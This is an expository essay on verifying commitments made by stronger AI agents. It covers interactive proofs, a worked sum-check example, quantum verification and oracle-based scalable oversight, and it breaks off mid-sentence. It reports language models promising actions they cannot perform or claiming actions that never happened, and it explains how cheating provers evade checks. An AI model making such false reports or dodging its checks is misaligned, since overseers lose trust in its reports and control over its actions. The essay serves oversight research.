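# How a weaker verifier can check a stronger agent's commitments

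## What is being checked when a stronger agent makes a commitment?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, doing tasks such as sending payments, booking services and answering letters. People who hand such work to an agent want to know beforehand how it will behave, and the agent or the company that supplies it can tell them. A commitment is a claim that an agent makes about its own future behaviour and that another party intends to rely on. Companies and governments make commitments too, and auditors and inspectors check them. Checking is harder with AI in one respect, because the agent may be so much more capable than the party relying on it that this party can't follow its reasoning or repeat its computations. But an agent is a program, and people can prove theorems about programs, which makes checking easier in another respect.

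Much of the relevant theory is older than the worry. Computer scientists began to ask in the mid-1980s how a weak party could check the claims of a strong one, and their motives, as Kolli and Anand recount in *Verification in ML* (2026), were cryptography, basic questions about computation, and curiosity. (The work is a set of notes on a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs.)

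### A commitment as a statement about a program

Researchers on multi-agent systems have long had a formal notion of commitment. In the version that Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, adopt, a debtor owes a creditor some action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless something releases the debtor. That records who owes what to whom. For checking, a barer form is more useful:

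> Program P, run in environment E up to time T, has property F.

P is everything that fixes the agent's behaviour, including the model, the code around it and its standing instructions. E is the tools, accounts, people and other programs that P interacts with. F is the specification, the exact formal statement being checked, rather than what people intended. It includes any conditions and release clauses. A promise in this form is either true or false, so the two sides have a definite claim to dispute.

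E is easy to leave out. Tang and colleagues measured how often language models make promises that they cannot keep in their environment. They gave 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent tomorrow, to four small open-weight models that had no tools and no information about their own set-up. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it cannot send such a reminder. In 45.9% of responses, the models either promised something they had no means of doing or reported an action that had never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of responses, but it also judged all the responses, including its own. It flagged too many responses as failures, but even after a harsh correction for this, the small models' rate stays above 31%. A verifier can catch this kind of failure by checking a list of the model's tools, without understanding the model itself.

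### Four commitments

Take an agent that will run a company's payments for a year. Before it starts, it commits

- (a) never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature;
- (b) to answer every complaint eventually;
- (c) to choose suppliers that a fair auditor would approve;
- (d) to keep no copy of customer data afterwards.

Commitment (a) resembles rules that careful firms want anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, recommends explicit approval from the principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) before any irreversible or high-value transaction. The commitment is a safety property, meaning it requires that something bad never happen, so one bad payment breaks it permanently.

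Commitment (b) is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No record up to a particular day can refute it, because the answer might still come the next day. The one-year term does not settle the matter. If a complaint arrives an hour before the contract ends, either the agent must answer it within the hour or the answer falls outside T, and somebody has to decide which the company meant.

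Commitment (c) depends on a person's judgment. Nobody has a formula for what a fair auditor would approve, and the auditor may never look. Commitment (d) requires that no copy of the data remain, and it applies only once the work is over. A copy could be on a rented server, in a forgotten backup or, less visibly, in the weights of a model trained on the data.

### Three questions

Checking one of these commitments requires answering three questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

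1. Does P have F?
2. Is P what will run, and go on running?
3. Does F capture what people meant?

For (a), the first question is about code. An engineer might prove that the payment program never makes a transfer above £10,000 without first checking a signature. The second is about the machines and the people who maintain them, since the supplier could show the company one program and install another, or install the right one in January and replace it in March. The third is about whether the formal rule protects the company's money. Even if the proof were flawless, the company could lose money through two payments of £6,000 to the same recipient on the same afternoon, or through a £50,000 payment signed by a clerk who approves every request, because both satisfy the rule.

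*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design in which all three questions arise. Everything an agent does goes through a program called the Airlock, which addresses the first question by carrying out an action only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action respects the agreed clauses. For the second, both parties use remote attestation, a signed report from hardware identifying the program it has loaded, to confirm that the right Airlock is running.

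The third question takes more work. In their main example a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for at most 2,000 euros, fees included. What the agent proves things about is a record of the spending, and a record can differ from what the hotel actually charged. So Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions. Fidelity requires the record to remain a valid description of the world while the work goes on. Adequacy requires that whenever a record both describes the world and satisfies the clauses, the world is in fact safe:

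$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

Here *w* is the state of the world, *s* is the recorded state, ρ(*w*, *s*) means that *s* validly describes *w*, C stands for the clauses, and Safe stands for the protection the parties want. Once all of these are specified, arithmetic can be enough to prove adequacy. For example, spending stays within the budget if it is no more than the recorded reservations and these are no more than the budget. But as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, proving the implication does not show that Safe correctly expresses the protection the parties had in mind.

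For commitments like (c), where no formula will do, the parties appoint an expert when they sign, for instance a particular model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. This makes F exact but leaves the whole difficulty to the third question, since the company wanted a fair auditor's approval and gets the model's instead.

Ciliberto and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require proving anything about the agent. It covers even malicious agents, provided they can't bypass the Airlock, so the program P that has to be checked is much smaller and more readable than the agent itself. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, also proposes checking actions rather than the agent. Each action would come with a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies a formal policy, which someone would still have to write. The company could check the proof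 without trusting the agent or redoing its computation.

### Where the trust goes

A check moves trust from the agent to the mechanism that does the checking and to the mechanism's context. The context is whatever else the verifier has to know about the world before the mechanism's result counts as evidence about the commitment.

Suppose the company's bank blocks any transfer above £10,000 that lacks a signature. The mechanism is the code that blocks the transfer and the machine it runs on. The context includes the facts that the agent has no account at a second bank, a human holds the signing key, and the agent cannot run up debts the company must later pay. Engineers can inspect a mechanism, test it and sometimes prove it correct. They know the context through common sense and experience of banks and colleagues, so they can seldom be as sure of it. Both belong in any account of the trusted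 base, which is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for a check to mean anything.

Two cryptocurrency disasters illustrate the difference. In 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, by exploiting a bug in its code. An attempt to prove the right property of the code might have exposed the bug. In 2022 TerraUSD, a digital currency designed to stay at one dollar, collapsed, and about $45 billion of market value was lost in under a week. Its price depended on traders' confidence in a companion currency. The collapse wasn't caused by a bug, and a verifier could have read every line of the code without learning whether that confidence would last.

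### In advance and afterwards

The company can check a commitment before the agent acts, or afterwards from the record of what it did. Checking afterwards mostly removes the need to answer the first two of the three questions. An auditor with the year's bank statements does not need to know which program was running or what anyone proved about it. She looks for payments above £10,000 and asks to see the signatures. She does need to know that the statements are complete, and her audit does not show whether the £10,000 rule was sensible.

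In the game theory paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call a commitment "ex post verifiable" if others can detect a deviation by observing the game, as with a promise never to make a certain move. They consider this property close to necessary for any outside enforcement. A court, for example, cannot punish a breach that nobody can show. They contrast this with a player who sends a representative to play and promises that the representative will pursue different goals from the player's own. To believe that promise, the other players would need a clear view of how the representative makes decisions.

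(a) meets this standard well. (b) meets it once somebody adds a deadline, and (c) meets it if an auditor whom both sides accept reviews the choices. (d) meets it poorly, because if a year passes and no customer data surfaces, the company has learned only that nobody has used a copy where the company could see it.

Checking afterwards cannot stop a payment, because the money has already gone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists arbitrators and cancellation periods among its remedies, with the caveat that they work "only at human speed". Ciliberto and colleagues add that compensation cannot undo every harm, and that a legal duty would not by itself give an AI agent any reason to care about a breach. Their Airlock falls between checking in advance and checking afterwards. It examines each action just before it happens, so nobody has to predict a whole year of the agent's actions,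 and it blocks a forbidden payment before the money leaves the account.

### Provers and verifiers

The theory that began in the 1980s has a standard cast. The prover is the stronger, untrusted party, which tries to convince the verifier of a claim. The verifier is the weaker party, which accepts or rejects it. Here the agent or its supplier plays the prover and the company plays the verifier. A good method of checking has two properties:

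- Completeness: the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly argued, with high probability.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

The last four words are what separates this from ordinary software testing. A tester usually assumes that nobody designed the program to pass the test while misbehaving elsewhere. Soundness has to hold even if somebody did. (If it holds against a prover of unlimited power, the method is a proof; if it holds only against provers that cannot break some cryptographic assumption, the method is an argument.)

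A guarantee that holds only with "high probability" can still be strong, because repeating the check quickly reduces the chance of accepting a false claim. Suppose a false claim survives one round of checking with probability 1/2, and the verifier makes fresh random choices in every round. The claim then survives *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. A rejection is less conclusive than an acceptance, because, as Kolli and Anand point out, the verifier may simply be unconvinced by a true claim. An agent that would keep its commitment but cannot produce the argument for it fails the check, just as a lying agent would.

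### How hard the claims are

Complexity theory sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. Below, "quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

- P (no relation to the program P above) contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, such as whether a list of payments includes one above £10,000.
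- NP contains the questions where a yes has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, such as whether a road map allows a round trip through every town exactly once: the prover sends the trip and the verifier traces it.
- coNP contains the questions where a no has such a certificate, such as whether a road map allows no round trip of that kind, which a single trip would refute.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as whether a program with limited memory can ever reach a forbidden state.

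Commitments tend to be among the claims on this list that are hard to check. The claim that a program "never pays out over £10,000 without a signature" covers every invoice and message the program might receive. One bad invoice would refute it, but to confirm it the prover has to rule out every possible bad invoice, and there is no obvious short certificate for that.

Kolli and Anand make the same point with graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The prover can show that two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points by sending the relabelling that turns one into the other. The obvious way to show that two graphs are different is to try every relabelling and check that none works, but graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible relabellings.

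The complexity of deciding whether a program will never take a given action can rise from coNP to PSPACE when the program can run for a very long time and store its past inputs. If its memory is unlimited, no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Whether P and NP differ is an open problem, so nobody has proved that finding a certificate is ever fundamentally harder than checking one. In practice finding one is much harder, and Ciliberto and colleagues rely on this by having the agent do all the searching for proofs while the Airlock only checks what the agent finds.

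In most of these theorems, the verifier is weaker than the prover only in computing time: it must finish quickly, while the prover has no time limit. Kolli and Anand list other limitations that a real client may have, such as less memory, less or worse data, or no access to a model except by asking it questions. The company in the example probably has all of these. Its finance director may also not know that a supplier has overcharged three other firms, and she may be bad at spotting a flaw in a clever argument.

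Software can make up for part of the missing skill. The verifier can run a proof checker without understanding the proof, as long as she understands the statement being proved. A faster computer doesn't help with missing knowledge, because the fact about the supplier is not in the computer. The theorems also assume that the verifier carries out its own steps without mistakes, but a tired auditor may make some.

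## How can a weak verifier check a claim it could not work out itself?

Suppose again that there are two graphs of 20 points, and a prover claims they differ in more than their labels. The verifier can't try every relabelling, but she can test the prover. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs and shuffles its labels, then sends the prover the result and asks which graph she started from. If the graphs differ in more than their labels, a strong enough prover can answer correctly every time. If they differ only in their labels, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A lying prover passes each round with probability 1/2, so repeating the test soon exposes it.

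Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for this problem in 1987, according to *Lecture Notes 22* from a Boston University course. The verifier only needs to ask a question whose answer she knows and a lying prover doesn't, so she can check the claim without learning what makes the graphs different.

The verifier needs both randomness and interaction. According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, if the verifier makes no random choices, the prover can predict every question and send the whole conversation at once. The verifier can then check only claims that have short certificates, which are the claims in NP. The notes also report that many complexity theorists suspect the verifier gains nothing over NP if it makes random choices but the prover sends only one message.

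### From a program to a polynomial

The graph test only works for graphs. In 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised a more general method, the sum-check protocol. It works for any claim about the sum of a polynomial's values, including claims about what a program does on all its inputs.

Imagine a very simple payment controller that reads three bits from each invoice:

- x₁ is 1 if the amount is above £10,000;
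- x₂ is 1 if the invoice is marked urgent;
- x₃ is 1 if a human has signed.

Suppose a programmer has let urgent invoices skip the signature check. The controller then breaks commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature, on exactly one of its eight possible inputs: large, urgent and unsigned. As a logical formula, the violation is "x₁ and x₂ and not x₃". To turn a formula into a polynomial, replace "not x" by 1 − x, "x and y" by xy, and "x or y" by x + y − xy. This gives

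$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2(1-x_3)$$

which is 1 on a violating input and 0 on the others. Adding up g over all eight inputs therefore counts the violations, and the controller keeps the commitment only if the count is 0.

The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any invoice, such as x₁ = 37, and the protocol depends on these values. The protocol does all arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The numbers from 0 to 100 then form a field, so we can add, subtract, multiply and divide them by the usual rules.

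A program can fail on a single input out of 2^300, and someone who tests random inputs will almost certainly miss it. The extra points help because two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable meet in at most *d* points, just as two different straight lines meet in at most one. If the field is much larger than *d*, a prover that sends the wrong polynomial is therefore wrong at nearly every point, and checking a single random point will usually reveal the error.

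### Catching a false count

The true count is 1 and the prover claims 0. With eight inputs the verifier could do the count herself, but the method below is the same for inputs of any length.

In round 1 she asks for the count with x₁ left open:

$$g_1(X)=\sum_{x_2,x_3\in\{0,1\}} g(X,x_2,x_3)$$

The correct line is X, since only x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 contributes to the sum. But the line's values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total of 0, and for X they add up to 1. So the prover instead sends g₁(X) = 0, which would be correct for a controller with no violations and passes the check because 0 + 0 = 0. The verifier then draws a random number from the field, 37, and asks the prover to justify the line's value there. The prover's line gives 0 at 37 and the correct line gives 37, so the prover still has a false claim to defend.

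Round 2 fixes x₁ at 37 and leaves x₂ open. The honest line is 37X. The prover needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, so it sends 5 − 10X, whose values are 5 and −5. The verifier draws 60. At X = 60, the prover's line gives −595, which is 11 modulo 101, while the honest line gives 2,220, which is 99 modulo 101.

Round 3 also fixes x₂ at 60 and leaves x₃ open. An honest prover would send 99(1 − X). This prover's values at 0 and 1 must add up to 11, so it sends 11(1 − X) instead. The verifier draws 82, and the prover's line gives 11 × (−81), which is 18 modulo 101.

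Every variable now has a number, so the verifier can work out g herself:

$$g(37,60,82)=37\cdot 60\cdot(1-82)=-179{,}820\equiv 61 \pmod{101}$$

The prover's last line requires 18. She rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if the verifier draws the one number where its false line crosses the honest one. That number was 0 in round 1, 13 in round 2 and 1 in round 3. If she draws it in any round, the false claim becomes a true one, so the prover can answer honestly from then on and she accepts a wrong count. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 3/101 overall, or about 3%.

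MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove that, in general, the chance of accepting a false sum is at most *md*/|F|, where *m* is the number of variables, *d* is the highest degree in any one variable and |F| is the number of elements in the field. With a 128-bit prime in place of 101, the chance in this example falls below one in 10^37.

This bound holds however intelligent the prover is, because the prover can choose its false line but not the point where the verifier checks it. The prover must also be unable to predict that point. If it had known that 37 was coming, it could have sent 41 + 19X in round 1. The values at 0 and 1 are 41 and 60, which add up to 101, or 0 in this field, and the value at 37 is 37, the same as on the honest line. Every later answer could then be honest, and the verifier would accept the false count with certainty. So she has to draw each number after the line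 has arrived, from a source that the prover can't guess or influence, and that source belongs in the trusted base.

The field must also be larger than the largest possible count of violations. Modulo 101, a controller with 101 violations would appear to have none. The verifier must be able to evaluate g even at points that don't correspond to any real input. She can do this if g is a formula, but no auditor can say what she would decide about an invoice that is "37 urgent", so commitments that depend on human judgement, like (c), need different treatment.

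### How far one prover can go

Lund and his colleagues announced their protocol on 13 December 1989. By 26 December, Adi Shamir had extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of claims that can be decided with limited memory but unlimited time. IP is the class of claims that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, and Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the two classes are equal.

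The result surprised people because two years earlier Fortnow and Sipser had found evidence that interactive proofs might not even cover coNP, the class that contains claims like "no invoice triggers an unsigned payment".

Shamir extended the method from counting to PSPACE using the same kind of translation as above. A question about a program with limited memory becomes a formula that alternates between "for every bit" and "there is a bit". If a and b are the formula's values when the bit is 0 and 1, then "for every" becomes the product ab and "there is" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These products raise the polynomial's degree quickly, so the protocol needs extra steps to keep it low. The rest works much like sum-check, with the verifier setting one variable at a time to a random number.

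In the other direction, a single prover can't establish anything beyond PSPACE to such a verifier. A computer with a moderate amount of memory could go through all the verifier's possible coin flips, reusing its memory each time, and work out how often the best possible prover would convince her, which is enough to decide whether the claim is true.

A program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps before it repeats itself, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. By the theorem, an interactive proof can convince the verifier that the program never reaches a forbidden state in all that time, while her own work grows only as a fixed power of the number of bits.

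### The honest prover's bill

The theorem does not establish whether any real prover could carry out its part of the protocol. In sum-check with *m* one-bit variables, the honest prover has to evaluate the polynomial about 2^*m* times. For a 300-bit input, which is only about 38 characters of text, that means about 2 × 10^90 evaluations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The verifier would need only 300 rounds of easy arithmetic, but no physical agent could send her the first message unless the polynomial has some structure that allows a shortcut.

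This failure keeps the verifier from accepting true claims, but it doesn't make her more likely to accept false ones, because soundness doesn't depend on how much an honest prover can compute.

Sometimes there is a shortcut to computing the total. The example polynomial x₁x₂(1 − x₃) is a product with one factor for each variable, so its total is the product of three small sums, and a polynomial of the same form with 300 variables would need only 300 such sums. Real programs have structure too, and a supplier that understands why its program is safe may be able to write an ordinary proof without counting anything. But a faster way to decide whether a violation exists wouldn't necessarily be enough for sum-check, because the prover must send exact sums. The slides for Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* list as an open problem whether a prover that can't count exactly can still establish that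 a formula is never true.

Shamir's protocol takes the honest prover even longer. According to MIT's notes, the prover needs at least 2^(S log S) time for a program with S bits of memory. For 100 bits, that is about 2^664. The program has only 2^100 possible memory states, so proving the answer takes far longer than finding it.

### Provers that could do the work

In *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) asked what a prover could do if it were not all-powerful. They wanted a doubly efficient protocol, in which the honest prover needs only feasible work and the verifier needs far less work than it would take to run the computation herself.

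Their protocol starts by writing the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the result at the top. A low-degree polynomial encodes the values in each layer. The prover states the result, which is a claim about the top layer. Each layer's values depend on the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about one layer's polynomial into a claim about the value of the next one down at a random point. This repeats until the claim is about the input, which the verifier has. If the stated result is false, the prover almost certainly has to make a false claim at every layer, and the verifier can catch the last one by checking it against the input.

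For an input of length *n* and a circuit with S operations in *d* layers, the costs are:

- the honest prover's time is polynomial in S;
- the verifier's time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *d* and log S;
- the number of bits exchanged is *d* multiplied by a power of log S.

In this protocol, the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. It accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. These guarantees hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and they require no cryptographic assumptions.

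How much work the verifier saves depends mostly on the number of layers in the computation. If a billion operations fit in 100 layers, she saves a lot, because her work depends on 100 and on the logarithm of a billion, which is about 30. If each operation has to wait for the one before it, there are a billion layers and the protocol saves her no work.

The circuit also needs a short description, since the verifier has no time to read all of it. A trained neural network's weights follow no short rule, so they are hard to describe briefly. The verifier can either treat the weights as part of the input and read them all, or study the circuit once beforehand and keep a short secret summary. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that each summary is good for only one proof.

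For some computations, proving and checking the result adds very little time. Georgetown University's slides give timings for a sum-check proof that someone has correctly multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 tables of numbers, the kind of operation that makes up most of the computation in running a language model. The multiplication took 18.23 seconds by the standard method. The prover took another 0.13 seconds to prove the result, the verifier took 0.30 seconds to check it, and they exchanged 288 bytes of messages.

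Long runs with limited memory are harder because they have many layers. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cuts such a run into segments. If the verifier checked a few segments at random, it would probably miss a lie confined to one segment. So the prover first sends checksums of the program's intermediate states, and further checks spread the error from one false segment to many. A small sample is then enough. The prover's time is polynomial in the number of steps T, and the verifier's is polynomial in the memory S and in 2^√(log T). For a run of 2^100 steps, 2^√(log T) is only 2^10, or 1,024.

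But a doubly efficient prover still has to do at least the original computation. For a claim that the controller pays £400 on a particular invoice, that means running the controller once. Proving that it never misbehaves on any 300-bit invoice would take 2^300 runs if nobody knows a better method than trying them all, which is infeasible even if the protocol adds only a modest overhead. Doubly efficient proofs are therefore much better suited to checking each action as it happens, as Gabbay proposes with his certificates, than to proving in advance what an agent will do in every case.

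### Two provers kept apart

A second prover extends what the verifier can check, provided that the two provers can't communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a verifier who puts all her questions to one prover, then puts one of them, picked at random, to the other. The first prover could adapt its answers as it goes along, but the second hears a single question and doesn't know which questions came before it. Their answers will match reliably only if both provers answer as if reading from the same fixed document.

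That document can be exponentially long, far too long for anyone to send, and the verifier can still check it through a few well-chosen questions. Babai and colleagues proved that two separated provers can establish exactly the claims in NEXP, where a yes has a certificate that may be exponentially long and takes exponential time to check. Theorists write this as MIP = NEXP, with MIP standing for multi-prover interactive proofs. (If the provers share quantum entanglement, the class grows to include claims with no time limit at all.)

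The verifier now has to trust whatever keeps the provers apart, so two copies of the same agent on servers that share a network would be a poor choice. This arrangement also differs from debate, where the second prover argues against the first.

Applied to the payments agent, the results give the following scale of difficulty, where *n* is the length of an input in bits.

| Form of commitment | Example | Class | How the verifier can check it | What the honest prover must do |
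|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a known input | "On this invoice the program pays £400" | P | Rerun it, or use a doubly efficient proof if the computation has few layers | Somewhat more than the run itself |
| Some input does X | "Some invoice makes the program ask for help" | NP | Receive the input and run the program on it | Find such an input |
| No input of length *n* does X | "No invoice leads to a large unsigned payment" | coNP | Sum-check | In general, evaluate about 2^*n* terms |
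| A program with bounded memory never reaches a bad state over an exponentially long run | "However many invoices arrive, and in whatever order, the program never makes a large unsigned payment" | PSPACE | Shamir's protocol or its successors | In general, exponential work |
| A claim that needs two separated provers | "Some rulebook, with an entry for every possible invoice, satisfies all the company's constraints" | NEXP | Question two provers that can't communicate | Find an exponentially long document and answer questions about it |

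Commitment (a) belongs in the coNP row, or in the PSPACE row if the agent remembers earlier invoices. Commitment (b), to answer every complaint, belongs in the same rows if it has a deadline.

The classes describe the hardest cases, so a particular program can be much easier to check than its row suggests. A good engineer would try to write one of these easier programs.

### Commanding a quantum computer

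In all these protocols the prover is faster than the verifier, but both do the same kind of computing. A quantum computer does a different kind, and physicists believe that an ordinary (classical) computer would need exponential time to reproduce some of what it does. It works on qubits, the quantum versions of bits. Measuring a qubit disturbs it, so nobody can look inside the machine to check that it is running correctly. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could verify a quantum computer's results.

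Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani (2012), in *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games*, explain why a verifier cannot check a single sealed device without further assumptions about it. The device might be a classical computer simulating a quantum one, and the verifier could not tell from its answers. So they use two devices that can't communicate.

The test is a game named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. The verifier sends one random bit to each device, and each replies with a bit. If she sent 1 to both, they win by giving different replies. Otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. Classical devices can win at most 75% of the time, for example by always answering 0. Devices that share entangled qubits can win about 85.4% of the time, and no quantum strategy does better. If the devices could communicate, they could win every time or fake any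 other score, so the test depends on preventing them from communicating.

Reichardt and colleagues proved that the devices can score close to 85.4% over many games in essentially only one way. They must hold the right entangled states and measure them in the right way, apart from small errors and differences in how they store the qubits. The verifier can therefore infer a great deal from the score alone about what happens inside machines she can't open. By mixing these games with other tests and with the steps of a real computation, she can make the pair carry out any quantum computation she chooses. The number of messages grows only polynomially with the size of the computation, although Reichardt and colleagues call the scheme impractical.

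*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) needs only one device, but adds a cryptographic assumption. The verifier turns the computation into a set of constraints that a quantum state can nearly satisfy only if the claimed answer is right. The prover prepares the state. To estimate how well it satisfies the constraints, the verifier needs the results of two incompatible kinds of measurement on its qubits. A prover that knew which kind the verifier wanted for each qubit could make up suitable results, so the verifier has to hide its choice while still getting the prover to make the measurement.

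The verifier uses special functions to hide which measurement she wants. She sends a function for each qubit, and every output *y* of that function comes from two different inputs if she wants one measurement, or from only one input if she wants the other. The prover can't tell the two types of function apart. It applies each function to its qubit and reports an output *y*, which commits the prover to a particular state. The verifier then chooses at random between two kinds of round. In a test round, she asks for an input that produces *y* and checks it. In the other kind, she asks for a measurement whose result looks random to the prover. She holds a secret key to each function, which lets her decode the result she wanted.

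A cheating prover can pass one run of the protocol with probability about 3/4, according to *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019), so the verifier has to repeat the protocol.

Mahadev's protocol assumes that no efficient quantum computer can solve learning with errors, the problem of finding the solution to a large system of linear equations after someone has added small random errors to the right-hand sides. The protocol is therefore an argument rather than a proof, meaning that it is sound only if the prover can't solve this problem. A device that could solve it could work out which measurements the verifier wants, pass every test and report any results. Reichardt and colleagues' verifier doesn't need this assumption, but she has to be sure that no signal passes between the two devices she is testing.

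## What if the commitment depends on human judgement or the outside world?

Commitment (c), to choose suppliers that a fair auditor would approve, can't be turned into a polynomial, because nobody has a formula for the auditor's opinion. But both the agent and the company can ask her questions. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle, which is something anyone can question without being able to see how it arrives at its answers. Laboratory tests and other people's databases are oracles too.

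A program that consults an oracle can do everything else by ordinary computation. The agent's purchasing program might send the auditor 10,000 short questions, such as whether a firm's ownership is clear, and combine her answers by fixed rules. The company knows the rules but can't pay for 10,000 answers, so it wants to check the result with far fewer.

### Why sum-check needs a formula

At the end of sum-check, the verifier worked out g(37, 60, 82) herself, using the formula for a violation. Suppose that the auditor now decides what counts as a violation, answering 1 if she objects to an invoice and 0 if she doesn't. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with her on all eight possible invoices. Its value at a point *r* is

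$$\tilde O(r)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^3}O(b)\prod_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(r_ib_i+(1-r_i)(1-b_i)\bigr)$$

where O(*b*) is her answer about invoice *b*. At (37, 60, 82) none of the eight products is 0 modulo 101, so each of her answers affects the total. If she objects only to the large, urgent, unsigned invoice, the value is 61, as before. But the verifier can't know this without asking about the other seven invoices as well, and with 300-bit invoices she would need 2^300 answers. The prover could send her the value, but she couldn't check it, and the auditor can judge only real invoices.

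A protocol relativises if it still works when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle that both prover and verifier can question. Sum-check doesn't relativise, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP don't either. As early evidence against interactive proofs for coNP, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle for which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, doesn't contradict their result because it concerns computations without an oracle.

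Guan and colleagues also cite Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute, who argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. They reason that the people who judge an AI system's work are oracles for the theory's purposes, because we can ask them questions but can't write them down as circuits, let alone evaluate them at points of a finite field. Irving and Marshall offer this requirement as a rule of thumb. One exception is commitment (a), which has a formula, so the earlier protocols apply to it unchanged. Relativising also isn't enough to make a result relevant, because an oracle that both sides can question represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the agent's own intuition.

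### No short check works for every oracle

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol can do what the company wants for all oracles. They used a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. For every time limit *t*, they found a computation of about *t* steps that a verifier can check only if the number of questions she asks the oracle grows in proportion to *t*, so she could do about as well by running the computation herself.

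Barbara and colleagues proved that their first limit holds even when the requirements on the protocol are weak. The verifier may be wrong a third of the time in either direction, and she may hold a long conversation with the prover. She may also assume that the prover has limited computing power, so cryptography doesn't get around the limit. For claims that need a certificate, they also proved that the prover's messages must grow in proportion to *t*, even if the verifier can ask the oracle many more than *t* questions.

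The proof works by changing one answer. Suppose a program reports success only if the auditor approves all 10,000 suppliers on a list. There are two possible auditors, one who approves every supplier and one who approves all but a single supplier chosen at random. The company has the second auditor, so the claim of success is false.

A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but change the auditor's one "no" to "yes" before the program reads it. Its messages are then exactly what an honest prover would send if the company had the first auditor, so they don't reveal which answer it changed. If the verifier asks the real auditor about 100 suppliers, she has at most a 1% chance of asking about the one whose answer was changed. If she misses it, she sees exactly what she would see for a true claim, which she accepts at least two thirds of the time. So she accepts the false claim at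 least 65% of the time. Longer conversations don't help her, because the honest prover's program can supply all the replies. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because cheating takes hardly any more work than honesty.

Barbara and colleagues extend this idea to oracles whose answers are random. Real auditors are more predictable. An auditor who approves one firm will almost certainly approve another that differs only in its telephone number. The theorem therefore leaves room for protocols that assume something about the computation or about the oracle. (Two other ways round it are debate, which assumes that one of two competing agents is honest, and an oracle that signs its answers, which Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, use to avoid a loss of privacy that they prove is otherwise unavoidable in general.)

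### Spot checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Write *w* for a list of *q* answers, some of them possibly wrong, and let the program choose each question on the basis of the answers already in the list. The program C is ε-robust on an input *x* if

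$$\bigl|\{j: w_j\neq O(\mathrm{question}_j(w))\}\bigr|\le \varepsilon q \;\Rightarrow\; C(x,w)=C^O(x)$$

where C^O(*x*) is the result with the oracle's true answers. In words, no list with at most a fraction ε of false answers can change the result.

Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume that one mistaken human answer won't overturn the result. People make mistakes anyway, so a result that fragile wouldn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority view.

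However, the same program can be robust on an easy case and fragile on a close one. A majority of 700 to 300 survives 100 changed answers, but changing two can reverse a majority of 501 to 499. Asking more people also doesn't help if they all share the same prejudice, because the protocol treats whatever the oracle answers as the truth.

Robustness lets the verifier check a sample. The prover writes down every question and answer. With the answers written down, the rest of the computation no longer needs the oracle, so the prover can use ordinary interactive proofs to show that the list leads to the claimed result. The verifier then picks some entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle. If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, and the chance that *k* random checks miss them all is at most

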